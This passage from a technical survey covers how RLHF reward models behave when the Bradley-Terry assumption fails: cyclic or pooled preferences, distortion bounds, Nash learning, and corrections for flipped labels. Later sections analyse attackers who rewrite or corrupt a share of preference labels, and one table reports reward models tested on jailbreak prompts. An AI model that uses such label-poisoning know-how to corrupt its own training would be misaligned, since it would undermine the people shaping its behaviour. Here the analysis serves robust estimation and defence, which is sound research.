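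Sun, Shen and Ton mainly assume that annotators pick the better response with a probability of at least one half, and that this probability rises with the size of the true reward gap. The longer version of their work, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), notes that the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models are both special cases. The link function can be unknown, but a true reward must exist, and the assumption rules out biases that lead most annotators to pick the worse response.

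Their Proposition 3.3 gives a lower bound on how often a fitted ranking agrees with the true order, but only if the ranking matches nearly all the labels. With both tolerances set to 0.1, the ranking must match 99% of labels, and the guaranteed agreement with the true order is then at most 50%. A direct argument guarantees at least 98%. Under their assumption, the true order matches the labels at least as often as any other ranking does, so it also matches at least 99% of them. The fitted ranking and the true order can therefore disagree on at most 2% of pairs.

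When labels are noisy, misordering a pair on which at least 75% of annotators agree adds at least 50 percentage points to the error on that pair. If a fitted reward's excess error is 5 percentage points, such misordered pairs therefore make up at most 10% of all comparisons. Under the assumption of Sun and colleagues, the majority orders each pair as the true reward does, so the same bound holds for errors against the true reward. Together with the Pinsker bound, this gives a ranking guarantee that does not require the correct link function.

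As an alternative to Bradley-Terry, Sun and colleagues train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without showing it the opponent. They use the classifier's log-odds as the reward. If all responses to a prompt face the same mix of opponents, a response's win rate rises with its true reward under any link function that meets their assumption. If the opponents differ, ranking by win rate can be wrong. For example, under Bradley-Terry, a response with reward 2 wins 27% of the time if it is compared only with a response with reward 3, while a response with reward 1 wins 73% of the time if it is compared only with a response with reward 0.

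Sun and colleagues compared the two objectives in over 12,000 runs, with six language models and two datasets of Anthropic dialogues. They took the labels from an existing reward model, with error rates from 5% to 38%. To evaluate each fitted reward, they used it to choose the best of 500 responses and scored that response with the labeling model. The classifiers usually did better, and their lead persisted as the number of comparisons rose from 5,000 to 40,000. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

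The simulated annotators chose correctly with probability σ(β × reward gap), which is the Bradley-Terry model with rescaled rewards, so the runs do not test a wrong link function. The classifiers' advantage must come from something else, such as the reward class, the training procedure or sampling error. The experiments also measure the reward of selected responses, which depends on more than ranking accuracy.

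### Accurate rankings and poor policies

Suppose a prompt has 100 responses with different true rewards, and the fitted reward ranks them correctly except that it puts the worst one first. It orders 98% of pairs correctly, but the greedy policy always picks the worst response. If a language model produces all 100 equally often, best-of-4 sampling picks the worst one 4% of the time and best-of-500 sampling picks it 99% of the time.

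In experiments with language models, a reward model's accuracy also poorly predicts the quality of the resulting policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and finds that reward models with similar accuracy can produce policies of different quality. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), the best language models were trained with moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones.

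Even a perfect ranking can be a poor training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses policy-gradient training, which adjusts the policy in small steps towards a higher fitted reward. If the responses that the initial policy usually produces have nearly equal fitted rewards, the gradient is small and progress is slow, even if the responses are ranked correctly. As the variance V of the fitted reward under the initial policy shrinks, the time to reach a given improvement grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3). For policies with a separate parameter for each response, a reward that ranks every pair correctly can raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly compared with one that ranks at most a share 2/N of pairs correctly, where N is the number of responses (2% for 100 responses).

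Some ranking errors even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows that a mediocre response can gain probability and stall training if the initial policy produces it more often than the best response. Underrating the mediocre response then makes true reward rise faster. Shang and colleagues also propose accuracy measures that weight each misranking by its likely harm. These measures usually predict RLHF results better than plain accuracy does, but the correlation is sometimes still weak.

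These results concern training speed, but a more accurate reward also may not have a better optimum, as maximum likelihood in the three-response example shows. The reward fitted to the lopsided dataset agrees with the majority on 90% of comparisons, the most any member of the class can achieve, but its greedy policy misses the best response. The reward fitted to the balanced dataset agrees with the majority on only two-thirds of comparisons, but its greedy policy picks the best response.

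## What can be guaranteed when no reward function explains the comparisons

Maximum likelihood still converges when no reward function explains the choices. If each response has its own score and annotators compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores in the limit rank responses by how often they beat the others. That ranking can disagree with average utility, and more comparisons do not help, because populations with different best responses can produce identical choice probabilities. Some guarantees still hold for other benchmarks, such as winning at least half of all comparisons with any rival policy.

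### A cycle

Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. No reward function fits these preferences under any increasing link function, because each response would need a higher reward than the next one in the cycle.

If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry limit gives all three responses the same score, by symmetry. It therefore predicts an even split on every pair, which is off by 20 percentage points.

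Now suppose that only 10% of the comparisons are between C and A, with 45% on each of the other pairs. The limit scores become 0.44 for A, 0 for B and −0.44 for C. The fitted model predicts that A beats C 71% of the time, but A actually loses 70% of the time. A ranks first because annotators seldom make the comparison it usually loses. If A-B is the rare pair instead, B ranks first, and if B-C is the rare pair, C does. These rankings hold even if the rare pair is only slightly less common than the other two.

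### The order of average win rates

Let p_ij be the probability that annotators prefer response i to response j, and let s_i be the score of i. If annotators compare every pair equally often, setting the derivative of the loss with respect to s_i to zero gives

Σ p_ij = Σ σ(s_i − s_j), with both sums over all j other than i.

The left side is i's total win rate. If i has a higher score than some response k, every term on the right side is larger for i than for k. For any third response j, σ(s_i − s_j) is larger than σ(s_k − s_j), and for the comparison between i and k, σ(s_i − s_k) is above ½ while σ(s_k − s_i) is below it. So i also has the higher total win rate. If the scores are equal, so are the totals. The fitted scores therefore rank responses by average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count.

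*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this result and shows that it also holds with a squared penalty on the scores. The argument works for any choice probabilities. It extends to pairs whose two members are drawn independently from the same distribution, in which case win rates are measured against opponents from that distribution. It does not extend to restricted reward classes or arbitrary pair frequencies.

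Average win rates can favor the wrong response even if the majorities are consistent. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, each person always picks the response that gives them more utility.

| Response | Utility | Average utility | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6 | 60% |
| b | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 65% |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25% |

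A 60% majority prefers a to b and a to c, and 90% prefer b to c. The majorities rank the responses a, b, c, which is also their order by average utility, but the Bradley-Terry fit puts b first because b beats c so often. Without c in the dataset, a would come first, so adding a poor response can change which response ranks first.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they received. In their motivating example, a college-admissions assistant serves users who mostly come from high-income families. Most users prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students, so the fitted reward discourages mentioning it, even though the few who need the grant would benefit greatly.

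With pooling, the fitted order matches the order of average utility if people's utilities differ from the average by independent amounts with the same distribution for every response, and a mild further condition holds. The grant breaks the same-distribution assumption because its value varies far more between students than the value of other content does.

In general, no method can recover average utility from pooled choices. Suppose response a is worth 0 to everyone, and response b is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half. In a second population, b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half. Both populations split evenly between a and b, but b is better on average in the first and worse in the second.

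Researchers studied the effects of pooling using Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. Annotators had labelled one part of the data for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
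| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per response | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, low end of a score distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row fits a distribution of scores to each response and ranks responses by the 1st percentile of that distribution. This replaces an average over the two objectives with something close to the worse of them, so the improvement comes largely from choosing a different target.

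### Distortion

In these examples the choices don't show how strongly anyone feels. Gölz and colleagues study a more favourable case, in which each user follows their own Bradley-Terry model and therefore chooses less consistently between options they value almost equally. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user prefers x to y with probability σ(M(u(x) − u(y))), so M is again the largest possible reward gap. The learner sees comparisons from many users, perhaps only one from each.

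One measure of a method is its distortion, the ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. It assumes unlimited data and the population for which this ratio is largest. A method with a distortion of 2 achieves, in the worst case, half of the highest achievable average utility.

Some distortion is unavoidable. In one example, M = 5 and there are many responses, one of which is special. For 42% of users, the special response has utility 1 and the others have utility 0. For the other 58%, the special response has utility 0 and the others have 0.35. The first group prefers the special response to any other 99% of the time and the second group 15% of the time, for an average of 50% across all users. Users are indifferent between the other responses, so every pair in the dataset splits evenly.

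The special response has an average utility of 0.42, and each of the others has 0.20. With one comparison per user, no learner can identify the special response, because swapping the responses' labels would leave the data unchanged. The Bradley-Terry model fits the pooled choices perfectly by giving every response the same reward. All the guarantees for correctly specified models apply to that constant reward, but it contains no information about average utility.

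Making the majority's utility smaller and rebalancing the groups raises the ratio towards

(M/2) · (1 + e^−M) / (1 − e^−M),

which is 2.53 at M = 5. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a lower distortion if each user provides one comparison and there are many responses. At M = 1 the bound is only 1.08, because the logistic curve is nearly straight over that range, and averaging choice probabilities is then almost the same as averaging utilities.

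### A method that attains the bound

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit without fitting a reward. It returns an equilibrium strategy of a two-player game in which each player tries to produce the response annotators prefer. Because the game is symmetric, the equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy. In the 70% cycle, this policy chooses A, B and C equally often. In the example with utilities 6, 2.8 and 2, it always chooses a.

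The proof of its distortion bound is short. For every user and every pair of responses,

σ(M(u(x) − u(y))) − ½ ≤ (M/4)·u(x) − ℓ·u(y), where ℓ = σ(M) − ½.

If u(x) is higher, this follows because the slope of the logistic curve is at most ¼. If u(y) is higher, it follows because between −M and 0 the curve lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. Averaging over users replaces each utility with the average utility U. Now let x come from the Nash policy π_N and y from the policy π⋆ with the highest average utility. The left side is at least zero on average, since π_N wins at least half the time, so U(π⋆)/U(π_N) is at most M/(4ℓ), which equals the lower bound above.

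A Bradley-Terry reward has a weaker guarantee. The response with the highest reward beats an average opponent at least half the time, but it may beat the best response less than half the time. The proof therefore has to use the average opponent as an intermediate step and apply the inequality twice, which squares the ratio. The table gives distortions for an unrestricted policy when the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution.

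| Largest gap M | Nash learning | Bradley-Terry reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | between 1.45 and 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | between 3.48 and 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | between 8.0 and 25 |

If users choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, M is 4.6 and the optimal distortion is 2.34. Gölz and colleagues consider this quite reasonable for a worst case, although it allows more than half the achievable utility to be lost.

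The finite-sample version adds an error of order (1/M)·√(log(mn)/n)/μ_min for m responses and n users who each make one comparison, where μ_min is the sampling probability of the rarest response. With 100 equally likely responses and M = 5, keeping this term below 0.1 takes about 700,000 comparisons on a single prompt, if we ignore constants. The analysis treats each prompt separately and does not cover learning from similar prompts.

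### How the choice of pairs affects distortion

The gap between the two methods widens when the policy has to stay close to a reference policy. In an example with M = 5 and three responses, a, b and c, 97% of users assign utility 1 to c, 0.2 to a and 0 to b. The other 3% assign 1 to b and 0 to a and c. The average utility is 0.97 for c, 0.19 for a and 0.03 for b.

Users prefer a to b 71% of the time, but b beats c slightly more often than a does (3.6% versus 3.2%) because a few users like b very much. If the dataset samples c 150 times as often as a or b, nearly all the evidence about a and b comes from comparisons with c, so the fitted reward ranks b above a.

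This does no harm if the policy can choose c. But suppose the reference policy produces a and b equally often and almost never c, and the limit on divergence lets the learner concentrate on a or b but not move to c. RLHF then picks b and gets less than a sixth of the utility that a would give. In a similar example with M = 10, RLHF loses a factor of 500 in utility, and Gölz and colleagues prove that the worst case grows exponentially with M. Nash learning picks a, which beats b in direct comparisons, and its distortion bound does not change.

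If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF can be arbitrarily large even for a fixed M. The case that matters most in practice, where the pairs come from the reference policy itself, is open. The example above depends on a large mismatch between the pairs and the reference policy, so it does not apply to this case.

### Errors in the target

Knowing every choice probability exactly would not remove these losses. In the example with evenly split pairs, the estimator has no bias, the reward class is large enough and the link fits. The loss arises because the target is average utility, which the pooled choice probabilities do not determine. The exponential loss of RLHF, however, is partly avoidable, since Nash learning does better with the same data.

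Reducing the unavoidable part requires different data. Several comparisons from each user would help in the evenly split example, because users who prefer the special response to one alternative usually prefer it to the others too. The lower bound for several comparisons per user therefore covers only methods, such as RLHF and Nash learning, that give little probability to a response that loses to every other.

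Information about users can also make hidden context visible. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) considers systems that observe a user's settings and memory and can therefore serve different policies to different users. It examines whether the optimal distortion can hold for many overlapping groups at once, with an overhead that grows only modestly with the number of groups.

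The alternative is to restate the guarantee against a benchmark that the choices do determine. Average win rate is one. Suppose each of m responses faces k independently drawn opponents, and the learner picks the response with the best record. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ its true average win rate is within

2√( log(2m/δ) / (2k) )

of the highest. For 100 responses, k = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, that is 4 percentage points. This holds without a reward, a link function or consistent majorities. But the benchmark depends on the opponents, as the effect of adding c showed, so it is meaningful only if the opponents are the responses people would otherwise receive.

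### Offline bounds for general preference models

Winning against every rival policy is a benchmark that does not depend on the recorded opponents. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, study how well a learner can meet it from a fixed dataset. Their model allows any probability P⋆ of preferring one response to another, including cycles. For policies π and π′, let P⋆(π, π′) be the probability that annotators prefer π's response. The payoff to π is

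J(π, π′) = P⋆(π, π′) − (1/η)·KL(π‖π_ref) + (1/η)·KL(π′‖π_ref).

One player chooses π to raise J and the other chooses π′ to lower it. Both have the same equilibrium policy π_N, and the value of the game is ½. The error of a learned policy π̂ is its shortfall, ½ minus the lowest value of J(π̂, π′) over all rivals π′. If the penalty is weak, a shortfall of 0.05 means π̂ wins at least about 45% of comparisons against any rival.

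Their offline algorithm is pessimistic about preferences instead of rewards:

1. Fit a preference function P̂ by maximum likelihood from a class of N candidates.
2. Keep every candidate whose squared differences from P̂, summed over the recorded pairs, are at most log(N/δ).
3. Choose the policy with the highest payoff against the worst combination of a rival policy and a remaining candidate.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most

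4 · √( 2 log(N/δ) · C/n ).

The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all candidates and rivals, of a candidate's squared average error when π_N meets the rival to its mean squared error on the recorded pairs, with both errors measured relative to P̂. The data must therefore cover the equilibrium policy against every possible rival, whereas a pessimistic reward learner needs coverage of only one target policy relative to a reference. In return, the curvature constant κ disappears, because the learner never converts choice probabilities into reward gaps.

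Ye, Xiong and colleagues expect C to become extremely large for language models. They cite a training run in which the average ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the old ones exceeded e²⁵, or about 70 billion. This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't measure C, because probability ratios only give an upper bound. C can be much smaller if the candidates generalise across similar responses.

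Wu and colleagues prove that their result on greedy policies also holds for this game. Solving the game for P̂ is enough if the data cover pairs from the reference policy, and the shortfall again shrinks as 1/n. However, the required sample size includes a factor of 8η(e^(2η) + 4η²e^(8η)), which is about 95,000 at η = 1. At that value, if the two coverage coefficients were equal, the new bound would require fewer comparisons only for shortfalls below about 0.0003. With a stronger penalty, such as η = 0.1, the factor is close to 1 and the new bound is a real improvement.

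Both results assume that P⋆ belongs to the class of candidates, so they require realizability of the preference class instead of the reward class. This assumption is weaker because the preference class can contain cyclic preferences, but a larger class raises log N in the bound. If the class only approximates P⋆, the set in step 2 eventually excludes the best approximation unless the set's radius allows for the approximation error. The same is true of a shrinking confidence set for rewards.

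There is some evidence that preference models predict choices better than Bradley-Terry models. Ye, Xiong and colleagues trained both kinds of model from the same starting point on the same data. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test for reward models, the preference model based on Llama 3 8B was right 94.8% of the time and the Bradley-Terry model 87.8%, while on chat they scored about equally. The gap in reasoning is weak evidence of cycles, which seem unlikely in judgements of whether mathematics or code is correct. The preference model sees both answers together, which may make mistakes easier to spot.

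### A claimed jump in sample complexity

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims that any departure from Bradley-Terry, however small, causes a sudden jump in the number of comparisons needed to rank m responses. Theorem 3.4 states that this number is at least of order m²/γ², where γ is the largest error in the choice probabilities of the best-fitting model. This bound goes to infinity as the model approaches correctness.

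The proof does not support the theorem. For a pair that splits 50 + γ to 50 − γ, it derives a requirement of about log(m)/(4γ²) comparisons, then replaces this with m²/γ² without a valid argument. In a later step, the ordinary rate still holds when γ is small enough, which contradicts the claim about any γ above zero. The theorem also cannot hold as a worst-case statement about errors of at most γ. The problems with errors of at most γ include all the correctly specified ones, and raising γ only adds more problems, so the number of comparisons required in the worst case cannot fall as γ rises.

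Misspecification and narrow majorities are separate problems. When annotators split almost evenly on a pair, with a majority of 50 + γ percent, the number of comparisons needed to order it grows as 1/γ², whether or not Bradley-Terry holds. Even when Bradley-Terry is misspecified, the best-fitting model orders every pair as the annotators do if it predicts a majority of more than 50 + γ percent on every pair.

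### Win rates and utility

A policy can have no shortfall and still give people much less utility on average than another policy would. In the evenly split example, every policy wins exactly half of its comparisons with every other policy, so without a divergence penalty all of them are equilibria. Their average utilities range from 0.20 to 0.42.

Converting a win rate into utility requires an assumption about how individuals choose. If each user follows their own Bradley-Terry model and a policy π̂ wins at least ½ − s of its comparisons against any rival, the inequality behind the distortion bound gives

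U(π̂) ≥ (4ℓ/M)·U(π⋆) − 4s/M.

With M = 5 and s = 0.05, the bound guarantees the policy at least 39% of the best average utility, minus 0.04. The percentage falls towards zero as users become more consistent, and the bound guarantees nothing for users who always pick the response they prefer. This is because near-certain choices reveal less about how strongly users prefer one response to another.

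## Kinds of model error that a better estimator can remove

A better estimator can remove model error if a true reward exists, the reward class contains it, and only the way the reward produces labels departs from the Bradley-Terry model. The choice probabilities then still reflect the reward in distorted form, and an estimator that accounts for the distortion can recover it. Ordinary maximum likelihood usually converges to the wrong reward in these cases. The variance reduction of Ye and colleagues does not help, because it does not change the reward to which the estimator converges.

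### Random flips

Suppose annotators follow Bradley-Terry, but one label in five then flips at random. Consider three responses with true rewards 0, 1 and 2. For each pair with a reward gap of 1, the share of labels favouring the better response falls from 73% to 64%, so the log-odds fall from 1 to 0.57. For the pair with a gap of 2, the share falls from 88% to 73% and the log-odds from 2 to 0.99. The better response in each pair still gets most of the labels, because the flip rate is below one half. But no reward fits all three pairs under the logistic link, because the two gaps of 0.57 add up to 1.14 instead of 0.99.

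The resulting bias can change which response a policy picks. Suppose the true reward has weight 4 on one feature and weight 3 on another. Half of the compared pairs differ by a full unit of the first feature, and the other half differ by a quarter of a unit of the second. If 20% of the preference labels are flipped, maximum likelihood converges to weights of 1.32 and 1.75, because flips shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones. A greedy policy choosing between one unit of the first feature and one unit of the second then picks the second and loses 1 unit of true reward.

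The bias is harmless to a greedy policy if the feature differences z are normally distributed with mean zero. For any weights θ, the average of θ·z among pairs with the same true gap is then a multiple of that gap. Replacing θ·z with this average cannot raise the expected logistic loss, because the loss is convex and the labels depend only on the true gap. The fitted weights are therefore a multiple of the true ones for any increasing link function. The bias is harmful when different features appear in pairs of very different sizes, as in the example.

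### The corrected loss

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for a known flip rate f. Let ℓ be the ordinary loss on a record and ℓ′ the loss on the same record with the label reversed. Their corrected loss is

[ (1−f) ℓ − f ℓ′ ] / (1 − 2f).

The corrected loss is unbiased. Let ℓ and ℓ′ be the losses under the original label and its reverse. With probability 1−f the label is unchanged and the corrected loss is as above. With probability f the label flips, which swaps ℓ and ℓ′ in the formula. Averaging over the two cases gives ℓ a coefficient of [(1−f)² − f²]/(1−2f) = 1 and ℓ′ a coefficient of 0. The expected corrected loss therefore equals the expected loss on clean labels and has the same minimiser.

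*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) makes the same correction by adjusting the labels. It replaces each label y, which is 0 or 1, with (y − f)/(1 − 2f). At f = 20%, a 1 becomes 1.33 and a 0 becomes −0.33. For the pair with a gap of 2, where 73% of labels favour the better response, the adjusted labels average 0.88, which is the original choice probability.

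The table shows what four losses give for a single pair with unlimited data and 20% flips.

| Loss | Fitted gap, true gap 1 | Fitted gap, true gap 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Label smoothing, (1−f)ℓ + fℓ′ | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood with flips built in | 1 | 2 |
| Corrected | 1 | 2 |

Label smoothing, which practitioners have used against noisy preferences, shrinks reward gaps that the flipped labels have already shrunk. The third loss is the negative log of f + (1−2f)σ(gap). It is the negative log-likelihood of a correctly specified model, so its minimiser converges to the true reward, even though Chowdhury and colleagues class the loss as biased because its average differs from that of the clean loss. Its drawback is that it isn't convex.

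The corrected loss is convex for linear rewards. It equals the ordinary loss minus f/(1−2f) times the fitted reward gap in favour of the recorded winner, so a network that can fit every label can lower it without limit by scaling up its rewards. The learner therefore has to cap the reward gaps or stop training early.

Correction also increases the variance. At a flip rate of 20%, an adjusted label has 2.8 times the variance of a clean one on an evenly split pair and 5.2 times on a pair with a gap of 2. At flip rate f, the sampling term in the error bounds grows by a factor of 1/(1−2f), so the required number of comparisons grows by the square of that factor, which is 2.8 at 20% flips and 25 at 40%. Zhou and colleagues report a matching lower bound, which means no estimator can avoid the factor of 1/(1−2f). They also prove that the policy's loss shrinks as 1/√n, whereas the earlier analysis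 by Chowdhury and colleagues gave only n^(−1/4) in the general case.

The learner has to know f, and guessing too high is worse than guessing too low. If the true rate is 20% and the learner assumes 10%, it estimates the gap of 2 as 1.3. If it assumes 25%, it estimates the gap as 3.1, and if it assumes 30%, there is no finite estimate. Chowdhury and colleagues choose the rate by cross-validation. The rate is known exactly if annotators flip their own answers at random to protect their privacy, which is the case Zhou and colleagues have in mind.

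Zhou and colleagues tested the correction on GPT-2 Large with 1,697 synthetic comparisons about personal finance. With 38% of labels flipped, the corrected version of DPO beat the model before preference training 65.8% of the time, compared with 60.4% for ordinary DPO. With 47.5% flipped, the rates were 59.0% and 55.4%. Removing bias is unlikely to explain the second result, because at that flip rate the roughly 1,440 training labels carry about as much information as four clean ones. They also report that deliberately flipping clean labels and then correcting for it beat ordinary DPO. Clean labels contain no flips to correct, so the method probably helps partly by limiting overfitting.

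### Labels that an attacker rewrites

Random label flips are spread evenly over the data, but an attacker can target the records that matter most. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who can inspect the dataset and change up to a fraction α of the labels. When no labels are flipped for privacy, their estimator is ordinary maximum likelihood.

The proof adds one term to that of Lemma 3.1. At the true parameter, the gradient of the loss now includes (1/n) Σ b z, where b is the change in a label and is nonzero for at most αn records. In the norm that matches S, the length of this term is at most √α. Dividing by the curvature constant κ gives

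‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_S ≤ C · [ √α/κ + (1/κ) √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ) ],

again apart from a small regularising term. A pessimistic policy with this radius loses at most 2Λ times the bound, but the learner has to know α to set the radius. The first term does not shrink with more data. With α = 1%, M = 2 and C = 1, it allows a root-mean-square error of about 0.95 in the reward gaps.

An error floor of order √α is sometimes unavoidable. If fewer than αn of the pairs test a feature, the attacker can rewrite all their labels to match any weight the attacker chooses for that feature, and no estimator can recover the true weight. Randomly flipping 1% of the labels would barely matter here, since a reward gap of 2 would appear as 1.93.

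Zhou and colleagues show that if the feature differences vary in every direction, the error of the weights is at most a term of order α/(κξ) plus sampling error, where ξ is the smallest variance in any direction. This bound improves on the first only if α is below ξ. Since they scale feature differences to length at most 1, ξ cannot exceed 1/d, where d is the number of features. For 4,096 features, this limit is 0.024%.

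In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) consider a stronger attacker, who can also alter the features of the recorded trajectories. They estimate the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood, which fits it to the fraction 1−α of the records that gives the highest likelihood. In practice, the estimator alternates between fitting the reward and dropping the records that fit worst. They then choose the policy with a corruption-robust method for offline reinforcement learning.

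The floor on the policy's loss depends on coverage. If the data vary in every direction, the floor is nearly proportional to α. If they cover only the directions that the target policy needs, it is of order α^(1/4), or √α under a different coverage condition that lets the algorithm compute better gradients. At α = 1%, α^(1/4) is 0.32 and √α is 0.1, and these values are then multiplied by factors that grow with d and the length of the trajectories. Zhou and colleagues found a reversed inequality in the original proof of the first result, an error that had hidden a factor of 1/κ. The July 2026 version contains a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the feature vectors.

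Trimming biases the estimate on clean data, because annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model often make choices that are unlikely under it. On a single pair with a true gap of 1, the minority choice makes up 27% of the labels. Trimming 10% of the records removes only minority choices and raises the fitted gap to 1.47.

An attack does more damage if it comes after privacy flips. The correction for flips scales up every recorded label, including the rewritten ones, so the floor rises from √α/κ to √α/(κ(1−2f)). If the attack comes first, the floor stays at √α/κ. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends the analysis to general reward classes and general preference models, but assumes a slightly weaker attacker. Its corresponding factor is √(α/(1−2f)). For f = 40% and α = 1%, this is 0.22, compared with 0.5 for √α/(1−2f).

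### Outliers with their own offsets

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives each record an offset δ, so that annotators choose the recorded winner with probability σ(gap + δ). It assumes at most s of the n offsets are nonzero. The method estimates the reward and the offsets together, with a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute offsets.

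Their Theorem 4.4 covers a finite number m of prompt-response combinations, each with its own reward. It bounds the mean squared error of the reward gaps by a constant times (m + s)/n. The estimate is therefore consistent only if the number of outliers grows more slowly than the dataset. The theorem gives no bound for the policy.

With the penalty in the theorem, however, every estimated offset is zero. The theorem sets λ = 1/n and divides the log-likelihood by n, so an offset of size t adds t/n to the penalty and improves the fit by less than t/n. The estimator is then ordinary maximum likelihood and identifies no outliers. Its floor of √(s/n) is the same as the √α of Zhou and colleagues, with α = s/n.

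The practical algorithm uses a smaller penalty relative to the likelihood, and behaves differently. Under the ordinary loss, each record pulls the fitted gap towards its label with a force between 0 and 1, which is greatest when the label contradicts the fit. The offsets cap that force at λ. With a cap of 0.5 and clean data, true gaps of 1 and 2 are fitted as 1.49 and 2.62. When 20% of labels are flipped at random, the fitted gaps are 0.93 and 1.47, which happen to be closer to the truth than the 0.57 and 0.99 from the ordinary loss.

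This may help explain why, in experiments, the method beat the standard method on three simulated robots under each of three kinds of label noise. It also beat DPO in dialogue and summarisation with Llama 2 7B, both with and without added random flips. Bukharin and colleagues take the gains without added flips as a sign that the original data contain corrupted labels. But a capped loss also inflates clean gaps, which alone could change the policy.

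### An unknown link function

Kallus assumes that the same increasing link function applies to every pair but does not specify its shape. Random flips at an unknown rate are a special case. Under this assumption, two candidate rewards can fit the same choices only if an increasing function maps the reward differences under one to those under the other.

Comparisons among three responses restrict m. Differences add under either reward, so if a beats b by u and b beats c by v, then m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v). If this holds for enough values of u and v, m must multiply every difference by the same constant. In the example with 20% flips, a response that is one unit better wins 64% of the time, and one that is two such steps better wins 73% of the time. The learner can therefore infer that a 73% win rate means a difference of two units, without knowing that the link is a flipped logistic.

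The comparisons thus identify the reward up to scale and a constant for each prompt. The formal condition is that some prompts have at least three responses, all three pairs can occur in the data, and their gaps include every combination of u and small v within the allowed range. A single recorded pair per prompt can be enough, because the reward class connects the prompts.

Neither a greedy policy nor Kallus's target, the best policy within a fixed divergence from the reference model, depends on that scale. He analyses three estimators:

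- PSPO fits the best increasing curve from fitted gaps to labels for each candidate reward, and picks the candidate with the highest likelihood. It is consistent, but Kallus proves no rate.
- OSPO uses a smooth regression of the labels on the fitted gaps as the link. Errors in the estimated link have only a second-order effect, so under smoothness conditions they do not slow the rate.
- RSPO avoids estimating the link by ranking comparisons against each other. It looks for a reward under which records where a won have larger gaps in favour of a than records where b won.

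For simple classes, such as those with a fixed number of parameters, OSPO and RSPO both have an error of order √(log n/n), so not knowing the link worsens the rate by at most a logarithmic factor. It can worsen the rate more for rich classes. In one case that Kallus works out, OSPO's error shrinks as n^(−1/4) and RSPO's as n^(−1/12). With a million comparisons, n^(−1/4) is about 0.03 and n^(−1/12) is about 0.32.

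The step from reward error to policy error assumes that the reference policy gives each response either zero probability or at least some fixed minimum. For a language model that minimum is tiny, and the constant in the bound could be enormous.

Kallus tested the methods on synthetic choices with ten responses per prompt and 1,000 comparisons. He varied the link from logistic to one that is nearly flat for small gaps. A gap of 0.5 produced an 88% majority under the logistic link but only 51% under the flattest. All methods did well under the logistic link. DPO got worse as the link flattened, while OSPO performed best throughout. The practical version of RSPO also got worse, because it replaces the ranking objective with a logistic loss that the theorem does not cover. In a small experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter language model, DPO again got worse under a wrong link, but the practical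 RSPO was the most stable of the three new methods.

### Links that differ between pairs

The argument from triples fails if each pair has its own link function. A weaker assumption is that the majority favours the higher-reward response on every pair. Under this assumption, one can use maximum score estimation, which Kallus takes from econometrics, to choose the reward whose ranking agrees with the most labels.

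In Xing's example of uneven attention, where the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A, this method recovers the correct order A, B, C. It cannot recover the sizes of the gaps, because any reward with the same order agrees with the same labels. For linear rewards, however, knowing which side wins for every possible feature difference determines the weights up to scale, if those differences vary enough.

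Even then, the error shrinks at a rate of only n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons instead of four. A smoothed version converges faster if the links are smooth, for example at n^(−2/5) if they have two derivatives. Both objectives are hard to optimise. Replacing them with the logistic loss makes optimisation easier but gives ordinary DPO, with its original bias.

### What each method leaves

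The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. Unless otherwise noted, each guarantee applies to the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward gaps, and every row assumes that the class contains the true reward.

| Assumption about the labels | Method | Guarantee | Error left with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips at a known rate f | Corrected loss (Chowdhury and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues) | √(d/n) / (κ(1−2f)) | None if f is right |
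| Attacker rewrites a share α of labels | Maximum likelihood (Zhou and colleagues) | (√α + √(d/n)) / κ | √α/κ |
| Attacker alters labels and features in a share α of records | Trimmed likelihood and robust policy learning (Mandal and colleagues) | Bound on the policy's loss | Order α, √α or α^(1/4), depending on coverage |
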